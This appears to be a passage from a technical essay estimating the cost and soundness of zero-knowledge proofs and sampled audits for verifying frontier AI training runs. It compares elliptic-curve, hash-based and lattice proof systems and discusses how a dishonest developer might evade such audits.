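Folding all 10¹⁶ pieces at Nova's fastest rate would take about 86 billion machine-years. The random test for matrix products greatly reduces this, because the prover no longer needs a constraint for every multiplication. At the usual six operations per weight per token, a model with 100 billion weights would process 17 million tokens per step. With perhaps 25 million activations and gradients per token, the witness for each step would contain about 4·10¹⁴ values and need 400,000 pieces instead of ten billion.

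That is still too much. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) assumes that a GPU can prove a million constraints per second. At one constraint per value, proving the run would take about 13 million GPU-years, while the training itself would take about 800. At the paper's price of $2 per GPU-hour, the proof would cost roughly $220 billion and the training $14 million. At VeriLoRA's ratio of about 1,000 between proving and running a step, the proof would cost $14 billion, but VeriLoRA doesn't prove full training.

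The systems built so far are much further from handling a frontier run. Proving a million iterations one after another would take about 28.5 years with Kaizen and about 2.2 years with SUMMER, for models with only 10 to 12 million parameters. Abbaszadeh and colleagues have also tested recursion along a tree, so a developer with enough machines could shorten Kaizen's time by working in parallel. But a Kaizen training step uses 16 small images and takes on the order of 10¹⁰ operations, about a billionth as many as a step in the hypothetical run.

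Hardware faults would also get in the way of a complete proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one silent data corruption per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, which would mean roughly 70 to 700 in this run. An honest developer can't prove a corrupted step, because the step's output isn't F of its input. If the proof lags behind the training, the developer may discover the fault only after thousands of later steps have built on it. The developer would then have to retrain from the corrupted step or declare the fault as an exception, and a dishonest developer could abuse such exceptions.

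### The families side by side

The table assumes a piece with a billion values in its witness. An asterisk marks a measurement from a different circuit, task or machine, and "est." marks an estimate. Marked entries show orders of magnitude and can't be used to rank the systems by speed.

| | Elliptic-curve folding | Hash-based systems | Lattice folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion overhead | 10,000 constraints in Nova* | 1 million constraints for a full verifier (est.); 600,000 gates for Arc (est.) | 100,000 constraints (est.) |
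| Accumulator size | 32 GB (est.) | 16 GB or more for accumulation (est.); recursion passes on only a proof | 2 GB (est.) |
| Field size | About 256 bits | Often 31 or 64 bits, with larger fields for challenges | 64 bits in Neo and SuperNeo |
| Low-precision numbers | 10-bit values take a sixth as long to commit to as 64-bit ones*, but folding makes them full-length | Little benefit | Commitment work falls with the number of bits |
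| Final proof | 8–9 KB in Nova* | 43 KB in Plonky2*; 200–600 KB in many zkVMs* | Under 100 KB with a hash-based final SNARK (est.) |
| Maturity | Working library, with one serious flaw found and fixed | Production use in zkVMs | Mostly research prototypes |
| Main assumption | Discrete logarithms on curves, which quantum computers would break (the Ethereum Foundation already considers BN254 insecure) | A secure hash and bounds on error-correcting codes | Module-SIS, less certain since Anthropic's November 2026 results on structured lattices |

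The differences in recursion overhead, which motivated much of the research on folding, amount to at most 0.1% of a piece. Proof size hardly matters either, since a regulator can easily download 600 KB. The size of the numbers matters more, because it affects how much work every commitment takes and how much data the machines exchange. This favours lattices, especially for models trained in 8-bit or 4-bit formats. But the figures in the lattice column are mostly estimates, and only hash-based systems are both widely used in practice and plausibly secure against quantum computers.

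### Auditing samples during the run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to avoid proving every operation. They describe it for a dense model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters (in a dense model, every token uses all the weights). The proposal combines public commitments, a record of network traffic and a zkVM:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash covering the architecture, the dataset and the starting weights. The architecture itself stays secret.
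2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves one training step on them. This "genesis proof" ties the published hash to an actual computation.
3. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six tensors (arrays of numbers) in each layer at every step and add them to a public hash chain. A device controlled by the auditor separately hashes the messages between servers.
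4. Once the roots are fixed, the auditor picks steps and entries at random. The developer reruns those steps from saved weights and supplies the values.
5. The zkVM checks that the values match the earlier roots, recomputes the chosen entries and produces a proof. Recursion merges the proofs into one of about 200 KB.

The zkVM has special circuits for the floating-point operations that GPUs perform. For a multiplication and addition, a circuit splits each number into its sign, exponent and significant digits, then uses whole-number constraints to check the result and its rounding. This takes about 90 constraints. Activation functions use a table of all 65,536 possible BF16 inputs, and each lookup takes about 15 constraints.

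For each matrix product, the auditor checks 4,605 entries of the result. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. A full-step proof has 2.6·10¹³ constraints, takes about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, and costs about $14,000. A small challenge, which checks one operation against two committed roots, takes about 20 seconds and costs about $12.

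The suggested audit of a 100,000-step run has 10,000 small challenges, 600 medium ones and ten full-step proofs. Based on estimated proving costs, it would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. The slowdown in training would cost more, an estimated 2–10% of the budget, mainly because the GPUs have to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this slowdown on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs at 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for texts of 8,192.

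An auditor who only wants to know whether a run stayed below a compute limit could spend much less, about $15,000 to $25,000. If a developer secretly trained on twice as much data as it declared, half the batches would come from outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks would expose this with over 99% probability. The network record would also reveal extra training steps, which a proof of only the declared steps can't do.

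### Is the impracticality "paradigm-bound"?

Earlier studies judged zero-knowledge proofs impractical for frontier training, and one reported an overhead of about 500,000 times. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this impracticality "paradigm-bound rather than fundamental". They blame the fixed-point arithmetic in existing systems and the attempt to prove everything. The attempt to prove everything is a much more convincing explanation than fixed-point arithmetic.

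Proving floating-point operations actually makes a complete proof much larger. Rounding rules out the random matrix test, so the circuit has to check every multiplication. For 2,048 tokens, the model's dimensions imply about 2·10¹⁷ constraints, or roughly seven years on 1,024 GPUs. (The paper gives 5.5·10¹⁸, which doesn't fit those dimensions or the 82,000-fold saving that it attributes to sampling.)

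A fixed-point proof would probably need far less computation than the proposal's sampled proof, which needs seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. VeriLoRA took 327 seconds to prove a step of a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens, and up to 554 seconds more to commit to the weights. Scaling these times in proportion to parameter count gives about eight hours on one GPU for a 405-billion-parameter model, not counting the extra gradients in full training. The extrapolation is crude, and developers don't train frontier models in fixed point. But it suggests that the older paradigm's fixed-point arithmetic makes proving easier, and that the proposal's extra computation comes from matching what GPUs do.

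There may be ways to get both. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that an algebraic test for floating-point matrix products would reduce the main part of the proving work by a factor of 10 to 100. Das and colleagues have since extended approximate sumcheck to whole circuits, but their method still needs very precise numbers and has no implementation. Training with 8-bit whole numbers and exact 32-bit sums would remove the rounding problem, though Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say no frontier model does all its pre-training this way.

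The proposal is affordable because it leaves most of the run unproved. A "full step" covers only 2,048 tokens, while a step of 10¹⁹ operations on this model would process about four million. The auditor could use one set of samples for the whole batch, but each entry of a weight gradient is a sum over all four million tokens. At the same speed, proving a step that large would take about 17 days instead of seven hours, and ten such audits would cost about $8.5 million.

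Sampling also weakens the guarantee. If one entry in a million is wrong, 4,605 checks have less than a 0.5% chance of finding an error in that tensor. If a developer falsifies ten steps out of 100,000, ten full-step audits have a 0.1% chance of including one of them. The 10,000 small challenges have about a 63% chance of landing on a falsified step, but a challenge that does so will detect the fraud only if the operation it checks has enough wrong entries.

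A developer might need to cheat only once, by replacing the weights between two steps and training honestly from there. The network record might not reveal this if each server loads its share of the new weights from its own disk. An auditor would have to check every link between steps to show that the chain is complete, and the suggested audit checks very few.

Checking every link with samples would take relatively little computation. For each of 4,605 sampled weights, the circuit would open the old and new weight, the gradient, and the old and new moments, then check the AdamW update. This requires seven Merkle paths per weight, at about 1,500 constraints each, or about 50 million constraints per step. Checking a million steps this way would take only twice as many constraints as proving one step in full. The developer would also have to commit to the gradients and moments at every step.

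Folding suits this job much better than it suits a complete proof. Nova could fold 50 million constraints in 14 to 50 seconds, and a hash-based or lattice scheme could do the same with post-quantum security. The final proof would show that every update passed its check. It would catch a wholesale replacement of the weights but could miss a change to a small fraction of them. The gradients would still need their own audits. If a hash rather than a live auditor chose the samples, the developer could try many false versions in private, so the number of checks would have to increase to 8,840 for 128-bit security at the same 1% threshold.

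The proposal also depends on hardware and software that don't exist yet. The network device can't monitor traffic between GPUs inside the same server. When GPUs split individual layers among themselves, adding their results in a fixed order reduced communication bandwidth by at least 64% in the tests, so the developer would need custom software. The protocol also needs extensions to cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and estimate about 36 months to a deployable proof of concept. They think the riskiest milestone is a floating-point proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters. If the result is negative, they would have to redesign the protocol.

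### Lattices or hashes

The strongest public case for lattice proofs comes from a16z crypto, a venture-capital firm that helps develop Lattice Jolt and has a stake in the outcome. In September 2026, it argued that lattices would become the most widely used basis for post-quantum proofs. It mainly compared proofs to digital signatures, where most of the world is choosing lattice schemes because they run faster and produce shorter signatures than hash-based ones. Lattice Jolt runs two to three times as fast as the elliptic-curve version, and its proofs are at most half the size of those from other post-quantum zkVMs.

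The firm also disputes that hash-based proofs are the cautious choice. Many use Poseidon, rely on conjectures about codes and aim for less than 128 bits of security. In a 128-bit field, a hash-based system loses about 30 bits of security when proving a statement with a billion steps, while Lattice Jolt loses only a few. A larger field makes up for the loss but slows the prover.

Ethereum researchers have been moving towards relying on hashes alone and have dealt with some of these objections. According to BTC-ECHO's *Quanten-Gefahr*, Drake said Poseidon was dropped in August because new provers could handle a million ordinary hashes per second on a laptop. On 24 November, Ethereum Foundation researcher Kev Wedderburn recommended Keccak-256. CryptoPotato's *Ethereum Researchers Recommend Keccak-256 as Core Post-Quantum Hash* reports that it was harder to prove than BLAKE3, but the team preferred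 it because it had nearly 20 years of public scrutiny. The Foundation is also phasing out security estimates based on conjectures.

Anthropic's lattice papers appeared six days later. The Block reports that Drake said they vindicated the hash-only plans of Bitcoin and Ethereum. He accepted that the attack is wildly impractical but added that "history points to large constants melting". EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum’s Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan* reports that Buterin had already backed the hash-based plan in October while leaving open the use of lattices later. After the lattice papers came out, he called for new building blocks for more advanced cryptography, at least as a backup.

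Both sides are mainly concerned with blockchains, so their arguments apply only partly to training. Smaller proofs save money when thousands of computers have to store them, but not when one regulator does. a16z crypto measures its speed advantage against its own elliptic-curve system and gives no speeds for a hash-based rival. The Ethereum researchers' case is strongest for signatures, which mostly require hashing. Training consists mostly of multiplication, and the new provers for ordinary hashes work in binary fields, where, as a16z crypto points out, ordinary multiplication takes a lot of computation to prove.

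For a sampled audit, hashes seem the better choice today. The proof would cost a fraction of a percent of the training budget, so a prover two or three times slower would be tolerable, and much of the circuit for checking the links already consists of Merkle paths. For a complete proof, the same slowdown could add millions of GPU-years, so the benefits of lattices for low-precision numbers might outweigh the less certain assumption they rely on. Nobody has tested either choice on a large training run.

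### Switching schemes during a run

A developer could reduce the risk of choosing badly by making the proof system replaceable. CryptoPotato reports that after the lattice papers, Anthropic recommended "hybrid setups and agile systems" that users can switch quickly. A modular design helps. Jolt's developers replaced its elliptic-curve commitment and left the rest of the architecture intact, but they did this between software versions, not partway through a proof.

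For a training run, the natural place to switch is a checkpoint:

1. The developer finishes the old chain with a final proof and publishes a dated hash of it.
2. Both proof systems show that their training state at the checkpoint has the same digest under a standard hash.
3. The new chain starts from that state, with the same dataset root and the next step number.
4. The verifier checks both proofs and confirms that all of these values match.

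The digest in the second step has to come from an ordinary hash, because a circuit in one family can't efficiently open another family's commitments. For a model with 100 billion weights, the 1.2 TB state fills about 19 billion 64-byte blocks. One machine proving a million hashes per second would take about five hours to prove the digest in each system. The developer also has to link this hash proof to the values in the training circuit, which adds some work, but the total is manageable because it's only needed once per switch.

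Switching schemes protects only the later part of the run, so the first proof needs a reliable date. The verifier also can't let the developer freely choose the checkpoint for the switch after a weakness becomes known, because the developer could forge everything before that checkpoint and then continue honestly under the new scheme.

A stronger option is to prove the whole run with two schemes, such as one based on hashes and one on lattices, and accept it only if both proofs are valid. A forger would have to break both schemes. With complete proofs, this would roughly double an already unaffordable cost. With sampled audits, the proving cost would rise from about 0.33% to about 0.7% of the training budget, if the two provers cost about the same. Both proofs must use the same public digests, or they could describe different runs. Each must also hide the weights, since a leak in either would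 reveal them.
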